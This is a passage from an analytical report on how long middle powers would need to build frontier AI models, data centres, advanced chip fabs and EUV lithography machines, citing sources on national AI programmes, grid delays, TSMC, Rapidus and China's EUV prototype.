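| Japan | February 2024, with subsidies for developers | Among the two largest disclosed totals | 6,128 H200 chips in the public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 | Several, mainly for use in Japanese |
| India | March 2024 | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips shared among many users | Sarvam and Param2, February 2026 |
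| Britain | 2023 | £2 billion for public computing power | 5,448 chips in the supercomputer Isambard-AI | No national model near the frontier |

The UAE had the earliest success when it trained Falcon-40B, a leading open model, but that success did not last. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that K2-Think, a later Emirati flagship, builds on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The paper's author also helped to compile the CNAS index.

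The UAE's spending is a poor measure of how much it invests in models. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud at $3.54 billion for a little over 4,000 chips, which would be more than $800,000 a chip. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out to $30,000–50,000 a chip, so most of the money must pay for things other than chips. CNAS also warns that its national totals mix announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent.

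South Korea's A.X K1 is the clearest example of how quickly a team can get a first working result. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch. The project took about four months, and pre-training took 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips. Training required about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the number of parameters active at once (33 billion) times the number of tokens of training text (10 trillion). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and about 1/250 of its estimate for Grok 4.

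India has the most government-backed projects in the index, with 11, and its best-known models serve Indian languages. Japan and the UAE together account for nearly two thirds of disclosed government funding. Britain has spent mainly on computing power for researchers. It came fourth in a 2024 ranking of national AI strength that Chatham House reproduces, 16 places above the UAE, so broad strength in AI does not by itself produce a national model.

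### How long computing power takes

A developer that wants its own computing power has to buy chips, put up a building and connect it to electricity. Chips account for most of the cost, but they usually don't cause most of the wait because suppliers deliver them near the end of construction. But they are getting harder to buy, and CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint in 2026.

Electricity is the main cause of delay, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). New data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain. The wait is one to three years across the United States, though it can reach seven in northern Virginia. Large transformers, which change the grid's voltage, take more than two years to arrive in North America,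 and sometimes five.

Builders can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. In the United States this cuts the time to first operation from about 30 months to 18. But GE Vernova has sold all its turbines through 2028, and gas power is more expensive and harder to use for the very largest sites. xAI opened Colossus 1 in 122 days partly by running mobile turbines before it had formal air permits, and a public project would struggle to do the same.

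Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to first operation by averaging the two methods. They allow another year for the data centre to reach full capacity.

| Country | Months to first operation | Months to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| Britain | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

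These estimates leave out finding a site and getting permits, so the lead time would be longer if counted from a government's decision to fund a data centre. The starting point makes a large difference. The study gives six years for a Mumbai data centre by the company Colt, counted from the land purchase, but elsewhere uses about three and a half years for a Colt project in the same city. The researchers have only moderate to low confidence in their figures outside the United States.

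Leicht's plan for a frontier developer assumed that a big data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. By these estimates, only the two fastest countries build that fast, and neither would belong to his coalition. A German site would open about a year and a half later than his schedule allows, so the project would have to rent computing power for much longer or build elsewhere.

Europe's planned gigafactories are later still. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them. By June 2026 nobody had begun to build one, though Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five by 2027. Even if construction had started then, the estimates for the United States and Germany imply a first opening between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December.

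Small clusters are much quicker to build than frontier-sized ones. Mistral announced its computing business in June 2025 and had trained Large 4 in its own data centres by October 2026. Its 3,800 chips would need only about 5 to 7 megawatts at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give for larger clusters, and that much spare power is far easier to find than 100 megawatts. Within a year or two, a country can therefore equip a team to train a respectable model.

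### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. The model adds up what the owner would earn over twelve years by renting out Blackwell chips, starting at $10 an hour with the chips in use 70% of the time. It subtracts costs and taxes, adds an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end, and discounts later payments by about 6% a year. For an American data centre, the total is roughly $10 billion.

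Opening a year late reduces this value by $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity and $338 million for losing state tax breaks. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In this model, that price gap matters less than a year's delay, so a government would do better to speed up grid connections than to subsidise power bills.

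Almost all of the $543 million comes from the discount rate. At 6% a year, $10 billion received a year late is worth $566 million less in present value. The model therefore includes the loss from receiving money later but not the loss from falling behind rivals, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss but do not add to the total.

Delays could easily raise a country's cost of reaching the frontier. If training costs keep growing at the recent rate, a project that budgeted $1 billion for its training run would need $2.4 billion after a year's delay. A cluster that was large enough when the government approved it might also be too small by the time it opened.

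The UAE ranks first, with a data centre there worth 3.5% more than one in the second-placed United States. Finland and Canada follow, then India, and Germany is last. Small changes in building speed would reorder the list. The United States would fall to fifth with an extra year's delay, and India would rise to second if it built a year faster.

The ranking also leaves out the war in Iran. In the study's scenario of a prolonged war, which assumes a year's delay, higher construction costs and high insurance premiums, the UAE would drop to sixth. Because the model measures the owner's return, a country could rank highly by hosting American companies' data centres without gaining a frontier developer of its own.

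### The difference in scale

Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, is one of Europe's most powerful public AI supercomputers. Its 5,448 chips could have trained Large 4, though more slowly, because they are one generation older than Blackwell. Researchers from many institutions share the machine, so no single team could expect to use all of it for months at a time.

Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, has about 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is 100 times as many as Isambard-AI has, and its chips are newer. The five planned EU gigafactories together would be smaller than Colossus 2 is today, and xAI plans to reach a million chips. Europe would also split its chips among several sites and many users, whereas xAI controls all of Colossus 2.

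### Why these programmes are behind

A lack of computing power is enough to explain why most national models trail the leading ones. A model trained with one 250th of Grok 4's computing power would not be expected to match it. But Mistral's final training run was probably larger than those for DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so its size cannot explain why Mistral still trails both companies.

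Mistral may have had less computing power for experiments, which use more of it than the final training run. At $10 an hour, training Large 4 would have cost about $55 million, a twentieth of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate for a leading run in 2026. Mistral's big funding round also came late. It raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), and training must have been nearly over by then. xAI had raised $12 billion during 2024.

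Money cannot be the whole explanation either, because Moonshot's large round in early 2024 raised only about $1 billion. Distillation is another possible reason. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using it, whereas Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release". A developer that sells itself to governments as trustworthy has more to lose by copying a rival, so it may have to take a slower and more expensive route.

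Scattered funding explains the limited progress of Europe's many small projects better than that of the richest programmes. Two fifths of the countries in the index have only one project, and outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Merging small projects would at least give one team enough funding for serious experiments. But the UAE and Japan have large budgets and still have no frontier model. Most government money goes to infrastructure, which accounted for 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, but countries also need people who know how to train models in the data centres they build.

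Lost talent must have hurt Britain, most obviously through the sale of DeepMind. It is less of an explanation for Mistral, whose founders left American-owned laboratories to start a company in Paris. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. If that continues, other countries will find it easier to keep researchers, though bringing back those who left years ago will still be expensive.

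Demand for Mistral's models has been weak even among the customers most likely to want an independent supplier. Six national projects built on them, but none of those announced between March and December 2025 did, according to consensusdrift. During 2025, one new project per quarter chose Alibaba's Qwen, including projects in Thailand and the UAE. Several European governments built models from scratch instead, which spread European effort over more models and deprived Mistral of possible customers.

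The June 2026 cut-off may have improved Mistral's prospects. Mistral is now pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Extra customers would also improve the economics of computing power, since in the Carnegie model 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by 8.5%, more than twice the advantage of building in the UAE instead of the United States.

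Many governments, however, never tried to reach the frontier. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) gives this as one reason for the American and Chinese lead, contrasting the two countries' "frontier" approach with the "sovereign" approach of others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

A model can serve such aims well without being among the best. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the open Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. It would be a mistake to count Apertus as a failed attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

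Consensusdrift lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as pursuing models "aimed at the frontier", so different aims do not explain every programme's shortfall. South Korea's four-month project with 1,536 chips was not yet a serious attempt to reach the frontier. Mistral has made a serious attempt, and has already spent longer on it than Moonshot took to get there. Mistral's record is much better evidence of the difficulty than the other 21 models trained from scratch, though one company's record cannot prove that the frontier is out of reach for everyone else.

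## How long an advanced chip factory takes

Even TSMC, the leading chipmaker, now needs five to seven years to develop each new process node, build the capacity and raise output, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is longer than the 42 months Mistral has spent trying to reach the frontier of AI training.

Setting up an advanced chip factory involves four kinds of work, which partly overlap. The chipmaker gets permits and puts up a building, and it installs the machines. Its engineers develop the process, a recipe of more than 1,000 steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. They then raise the yield until the factory can make good chips in volume. The building takes two or three years, and a government can speed it up with money and quick permits, but it has much less influence over the process and the yield.

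### Permits and construction

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET study, covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started, or a little under two years.

| Region | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
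| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The fastest region's average is only six and a half months shorter than the slowest region's, a small difference compared with TSMC's five to seven years. But the averages include many small and simple fabs, so an advanced fab probably takes longer. The averages also leave out the time before construction.

Building a fab in the United States took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey partly blames American permit rules for the US slowdown. However, these figures count from the start of construction, so they include permit delays only when those delays hold up work already under way.

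Exyte, a German engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, starts counting earlier, at permits and design. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by Exyte, gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest reports the company's figures as 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe. The American figure runs until the fab can start processing wafers, while the Taiwanese one stops when the builder hands over the fab, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller. Exyte attributes much of the difference to experience, since Taiwanese builders put up fabs all the time and can work from drawings with half the usual detail.

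Exyte estimates that construction costs about twice as much in the West as in Taiwan. But machines make up over 80% of a fab's capital cost and cost about the same everywhere, so the whole fab is only about 20% more expensive. A government can offset this by paying the extra 20%, but that doesn't make up for having no experience in making chips.

### From a finished building to a production line

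According to Tom's Hardware, once the building is complete, the chipmaker must add lifts and ventilation and check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before it can bring in the production machines. A large fab holds about 2,000 of them, each with around 50 connections to power, gases, water and other supplies. A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

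Engineers must then show that the whole line makes chips to specification. This can take up to a year after installation, and longer for the most advanced chips, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*. Even if they copy a recipe from another fab, they have to validate its steps again on the new machines.

TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab, which will make 3nm chips, by January 2026. It planned to start installing machines only in the third quarter and expects volume production in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, volume production will start at least 18 months after the building was finished, even though TSMC has made 3nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022.

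A company with a new process also has to develop it, and needs good results long before it opens the fab to customers. TSMC's next node, A14, will enter volume production in 2028, but in July 2026 the company already had a yield close to 90% on test chips with 256 megabits of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors.

### Why good yields take years

A chip can fail at any step. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves a chip intact 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips will survive all of them. To get a yield of 90%, the engineers must raise the success rate of each step to 99.99%.

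Large chips make the problem worse, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table applies this formula to a small processor of 1 cm², about the size of a phone's, and to an AI processor of 8 cm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. About 60 of these AI processors fit on a wafer.

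| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² processor | Yield, 8 cm² processor | Working AI processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | 1 in every 50 wafers |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 40 |

A maker of phone chips might have a viable business with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, but a maker of AI chips would get only about one working processor from each wafer. If a wafer cost $20,000 to process, each working processor would cost about $18,000, compared with about $740 at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Actual AI chips have better yields because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but large chips still need a process with fewer defects than small chips do. TSMC begins production with technically easier products and then moves on to harder ones, according to 环球网.

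Engineers reduce defects through repeated rounds of tests and adjustments, so progress depends heavily on how long each round takes. Suppose each round takes three months and removes a fifth of the remaining defects. Going from 0.5 defects per square centimetre to 0.1 would then take just over seven rounds, or about 22 months. With one-month rounds, it would take about seven months. These figures are only illustrative, because engineers can run several experiments at once.

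Processing more wafers also helps engineers identify faults. A fault that affects one wafer in 1,000 will turn up about 40 times a month in a fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month, but only about once on a pilot line that processes 1,000. After seeing it once, the engineers may not be able to tell it from an accident.

TSMC's finances suggest how long the last stage can take. The company began volume production at 3nm in late 2022, but expected the node to reach its average gross margin only in the second half of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Prices and the cost of new machines also affect margins, so yield alone does not explain those four years. But a new company would have to get through a similar period without income from profitable older nodes.

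### An experienced company in a new country

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, according to Nenni's *About TSMC Arizona*. Construction began in April 2021, and MacRumors' *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021) reported that mass production would start in the first quarter of 2024.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its Arizona plant to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers, according to RTTNews' *TSMC Delays Start Of Chip Production In Arizona Plant*. PCIM News' *TSMC delays opening of Arizona plant for a second time* also lists licensing problems and Covid as reasons. The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date, according to a TSMC statement posted on SemiWiki.

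TSMC also delayed its second fab, moving the target from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2024). In January 2026, it set the target at the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan.

| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 4nm | 3nm |
| Announcement | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| First target for production | First quarter of 2024 | 2026 |
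| Target after the delay | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Actual or latest date for volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Second half of 2027 |
| Months from announcement to volume production | 53–55 | 55–60 |

Both fabs therefore take between four and a half and five years, although TSMC had already developed the processes and found the customers. That is a reasonable minimum for a country without Taiwan's builders, even when it attracts the best chipmaker.

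Despite the long wait, the first fab manufactured chips well. By October 2024, its yields were higher than those at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune. TSMC could send engineers and a tested recipe to Arizona, so it did not have to learn the process from the beginning. American workers also trained in Taiwan while the fab was under construction.

But the host country gets an older process. TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with the company's researchers there. Arizona will get 3nm production nearly five years after Taiwan did, and Japan will get it in 2028. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, including factories for 2nm and below, but its schedule for the latest $100 billion depends on the market.

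The American government promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding. The United States is also home to many of TSMC's largest customers, an advantage few middle powers could offer.

### A new company in a country that has fallen behind

Japan has suppliers, engineers and a long history in chips, but it no longer had a company making leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do calculations. In 2022 Rapidus set out to go straight to 2nm with technology licensed from IBM (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). IBM had shown a 2nm test chip in 2021 but had given up its own fabs in 2015, so Rapidus licensed technology that worked in a laboratory and had no factory to copy a proven process from.

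Rapidus broke ground on its Hokkaido factory in September 2023 and started its pilot line 19 months later, in April 2025. That matches the average for Japanese factories in VerWey's data, although VerWey measures the time until production starts.

In July 2025 Rapidus printed its first prototype with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that controls the current surrounds the channel that carries it. The company's president would not say how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). Rapidus later planned to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 and to roughly quadruple output within a year (Wang, in *Rapidus aims for 2nm ramp in FY2027 with fourfold capacity boost*).

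Going from single transistors to memory cells proved difficult. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) explains that an SRAM cell usually contains several transistors whose electrical behaviour must match closely, and that a processor may have hundreds of millions of these cells. If one cell in a million failed, a processor with 300 million cells would have 300 faulty ones. Spare cells can replace some of these, but only if the process can make some reliable cells.

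Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to keep to its schedule. In November it still had none and was at least months behind, according to unnamed insiders in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this because Rapidus keeps the details of its research confidential. If the insiders are right, Rapidus had no working cells 11 to 16 months before its planned start of volume production, while TSMC had nearly 90% yields on SRAM at least 17 months before its planned volume production of A14.

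In December, the newspaper Nikkei reported that Rapidus would split its launch. The company had intended to finish two process design kits by March 2027, a standard one for cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centres. It now expects to deliver the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. Standard chips would still enter production by March 2028, but probably in small numbers. The AI chips, which are likely to bring in large orders, would follow in fiscal 2028 or later.

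Even that date looks optimistic. A customer that received the kit in January 2028 would have 15 months until the end of the fiscal year to finish its design, test the first chips, correct any mistakes and start volume production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says customers need about five years to learn a new technology, try it on test chips and build up production with the manufacturer. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but even if they needed only half as long, few AI chips from Rapidus would be ready before mid-2030.

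Rapidus blames the delay on potential customers' rising demands as AI advances, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). That explanation is plausible for the design kit, but it does not explain the trouble with memory cells or the other production problems that Nikkei also reported. Rising demands are also a normal risk for a latecomer, because customers compare it with what TSMC can offer by the time the latecomer's fab opens. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in late 2025 and should be making A14 chips in 2028.

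Money has not been the main constraint so far. The Japanese government had provided Rapidus with 2.6 trillion yen (about $17 billion) by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is rather more than the total Reuters gives. But TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 alone. At that rate, it would spend $17 billion in a little over three months.

Rapidus hopes to avoid direct competition by processing wafers one at a time, while larger fabs process many of them in batches. It could then deliver small orders quickly, and its engineers would get experimental results sooner. This is a sensible way to shorten the learning process. In July, Rapidus was talking to some 60 potential customers, according to James. But small orders mean fewer wafers to learn from, and they would make it harder to cover the cost of the fab.

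Rapidus planned to bring in more cash from its operations than it spends by fiscal 2029 and to list on the stock market in fiscal 2031. Faisal says both targets may now be harder to reach. Japan's economy minister promised in October to keep supporting the company until it is financially viable, a commitment with no fixed end date.

### India and the Gulf

A country with little chipmaking has to develop suppliers and a workforce as well as build a factory. India has repeatedly announced fabs with established companies, but the projects collapsed when the lack of infrastructure became clear, according to a Gartner analyst cited in Cabral's *What will it take for the UAE to become a semiconductor manufacturing*. The analyst says a successful chip industry depends on hundreds of supporting companies, and that no newcomer has yet solved this problem.

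India made a more serious attempt in December 2021, when it launched a subsidy programme of about $10 billion. An early project by the mining company Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn failed in July 2023. In February 2024 the government approved a fab in Gujarat by Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, which would supply the manufacturing process. The minister in charge hoped for the first chips by December 2026, five years after the programme began.

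That fab would start at 28nm, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2011. The node is still useful for car and appliance chips but is much too old for competitive AI processors. TSMC took 14 years to get from 28nm to 2nm. A follower could move faster because it knows which methods work and can buy better machines. SMIC got from 28nm to 7nm in six or seven years. Even at that speed, India would not reach 7nm until well into the 2030s.

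The Indian plan is more realistic than Rapidus's because PSMC already makes these chips in volume and can train Indian engineers on a proven process. For a country with no chipmaking experience, starting with an old node and an experienced partner is probably the quickest way to get a working fab, but it does little for the country's supply of AI chips.

The UAE has capital, plentiful energy and a government that can make decisions quickly. Cabral quotes estimates of $20–40 billion for one advanced fab and over $100 billion for several fabs with packaging and research. TSMC and Samsung had reportedly shown interest in building in the UAE.

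Two of Cabral's experts think the UAE could succeed in five to seven years or more, one of them only "under optimal conditions". An analyst at the research company IDC expects a "meaningful" industry, one that brings economic benefits and can last, to take over a decade. These estimates could both be right if a fab opens within seven years and needs several more to develop local suppliers and become profitable. Judging by TSMC's record in Arizona, opening a fab in even five years would be ambitious for a country with a much smaller chip industry than the US.

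Abu Dhabi's experience also shows that buying a chipmaker does not guarantee the ability to make the most advanced chips. Since 2009 it has been the main investor in GlobalFoundries, which took over the fabs of the American chip company AMD. GlobalFoundries had working fabs, experienced engineers and a wealthy owner, which is more than most newcomers can expect, but it stopped developing its 7nm process in 2018 to concentrate on older and more specialised chips.

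### What a fab does not supply

A country with a successful processor fab would still depend on others for high-bandwidth memory. Memory was so scarce in 2026 that Wei said he envied one memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with less than 68% at TSMC.

Making high-bandwidth memory is a separate and equally slow project. China's CXMT began in 2016 and was producing ordinary memory chips by 2019, but it has yet to prove itself in high-bandwidth memory. Established companies also need years to add capacity in a new country. In April 2024, SK Hynix announced a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the second half of 2028, more than four years later. Memory makers also depend on TSMC for some of the base dies on which they stack their chips.

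Packaging plants are quicker to build, and Miller estimates they take 18 to 24 months. But packaging capacity for AI chips is hard to get, and in July 2026 Wei said the shortage was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let customers buy more of TSMC's wafers.

Packaging has its own yield problem. An Nvidia Blackwell package contains two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. If a manufacturer attached each of the ten parts correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of the packages would work. At 95%, only about 60% would, and each failure could waste expensive working parts.

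TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona a year after its first fab there began volume production. If the plant took as long as Miller's estimate, it would open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Until then, customers who need advanced packaging have to send their wafers abroad or find another supplier nearby. A country can avoid this delay by building its fab and packaging plant at the same time, but it must then pay for both before either earns anything.

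Chip design has to progress alongside the fab, and engineers may have to redo some work whenever the manufacturer changes its design kit. A country with few design companies must persuade foreign ones to take that risk, as Rapidus is trying to do.

Some materials would still come from abroad. VerWey points out that many chipmaking chemicals have a limited shelf life, so a government cannot stockpile them indefinitely. Producing the raw materials at home could require new mines and refineries, each with its own permits. Relying on allies that already have such mines and refineries would be faster.

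Established chipmakers manage these risks by spreading their purchases. In April 2026, as conflict in the Middle East pushed up the price of certain chemicals and gases, TSMC expected no immediate disruption because it bought helium and hydrogen from several regions and kept a reserve. A new fab would have to arrange similar contracts before it had many customer orders to show suppliers.

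## How long lithography machines take

A new fab can buy its lithography machines, as TSMC's fabs do, but a country that wants to do without foreign suppliers would have to make its own. EUV machines took far longer to develop than any frontier model or chip factory. Companies began organised work on them in 1997 and made the first chips for sale with them 22 years later, in 2019. China is now trying to develop them faster, with thousands of engineers and heavy state funding, and its progress is the best evidence of how far a government can shorten the work.

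### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto the wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light hits it. The chipmaker washes away the soft parts before etching.

In one exposure, a machine can print lines as narrow as about k × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the mask, the photoresist and the chipmaker's skill. It cannot go below 0.25 for closely packed lines, and the table uses an assumed value of 0.3.

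| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Narrowest lines in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Process node names are labels and don't give the actual size of a chip's features. The narrowest wires on a 28nm chip are roughly 45 nanometres wide, so immersion DUV can barely print them in one exposure. On a 7nm chip they are about 20 nanometres wide. EUV can print these easily, but they are far too fine for a single immersion exposure.

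An EUV machine makes light at 13.5 nanometres by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough light at that wavelength. It has to hit 50,000 droplets a second, or more than four billion a day. The laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into plasma, a gas so hot that it glows in extreme ultraviolet. Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the plasma's temperature at about 220,000°C in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of ASML. Any tin that lands on the nearest mirror dims the light.

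Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary mirror would absorb the light too. The German company Zeiss therefore coats its mirrors with hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick, whose faint reflections add up. A mirror takes months to make, and even the best ones reflect only about 70% of the light. If the light bounces off 11 surfaces, including the mask, on its way to the wafer, only 2% of it arrives. With mirrors that reflected 65%, less than 1% would arrive, and each exposure would take more than twice as long.

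The machine also has to place each layer of the pattern within a nanometre or two of its correct position over the layer below. It does this while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold. Heat makes this difficult, since warming a 300-millimetre wafer by a hundredth of a degree widens it by about 8 nanometres. The machine has to measure such changes and correct for them as it runs.

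An EUV machine costs around $250 million, so it is only worth buying if it processes wafers quickly and rarely breaks down. A laboratory can produce EUV light, or even print a few patterns, long before it can build a machine that fast and reliable.

### ASML's path from research to volume production

Scientists had worked on EUV since the 1980s, partly with money from the US Department of Energy. When Congress cut that funding in 1996, Intel created a consortium called EUV LLC. ASML formed its own consortium with Zeiss in 1998, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Dylan writes that Intel supported the merger because it wanted more suppliers, while tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon.

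ASML received a licence to make EUV machines using American patents. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which had the same rights. That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the patents.

Most of the dates below come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026). The date of the first prototype comes from *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025).

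| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1997 | EUV LLC begins commercial development |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML produces its first full prototype of a commercial model |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, at 7nm |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV at 5nm |

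The first working prototype took four years, and commercial chips took another 18. Some of that time went on failed ideas, such as ASML's attempt to use xenon as the source of plasma before it settled on tin. Most of it went on making the machines powerful and reliable enough to be profitable for their buyers, which is where Nikon and Canon failed, according to the AI Futures Project. ASML could afford the wait partly because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in it. Dylan puts the total research and development cost in the tens of billions of dollars.

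Much of the technology came from other countries. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers respectively. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers. The Dutch government contributed mainly at the start, when it helped set up ASML in 1984 and paid for around half of its early research.

A newcomer would find it hard to recruit the same partners today. ASML owns Cymer, and it holds 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics and works for no other lithography company. Its contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Another country would therefore have to build its own equivalents of Zeiss and Cymer, and a company to assemble the machines. Even the Netherlands relies on American light sources and German optics for EUV.

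### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. A team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

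China's lithography project relied heavily on ASML's work. From 2019, China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Its recruits included recently retired ASML engineers, who worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The prototype contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines, and some parts from Nikon and Canon.

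How much time that approach saved depends on the starting date. The AI Futures Project considers the prototype roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, nine to eleven years after EUV LLC began. China reached that stage about six years after its recruitment drive began. But the government had made EUV a national goal in 2015, and counting from then, China took ten years and saved almost no time.

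China can build a prototype around parts salvaged from old machines, but it cannot supply an industry that way. The prototype's biggest weakness is its optics, because researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team made it that large to get more power after failing to copy ASML's compact design.

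In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with more than 15 watts of output. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese, and it is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer.

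The Chinese source converts a little over 2% of the power of its 1,000-watt laser into EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 250 watts of EUV light would take a laser of about 12,500 watts, which would also produce more heat and stray tin. The source can run continuously for 100 hours, but a chipmaker needs one that works for most of the year.

Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their export restrictions. He noted that a South Korean company has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this has little significance for commercial chipmaking.

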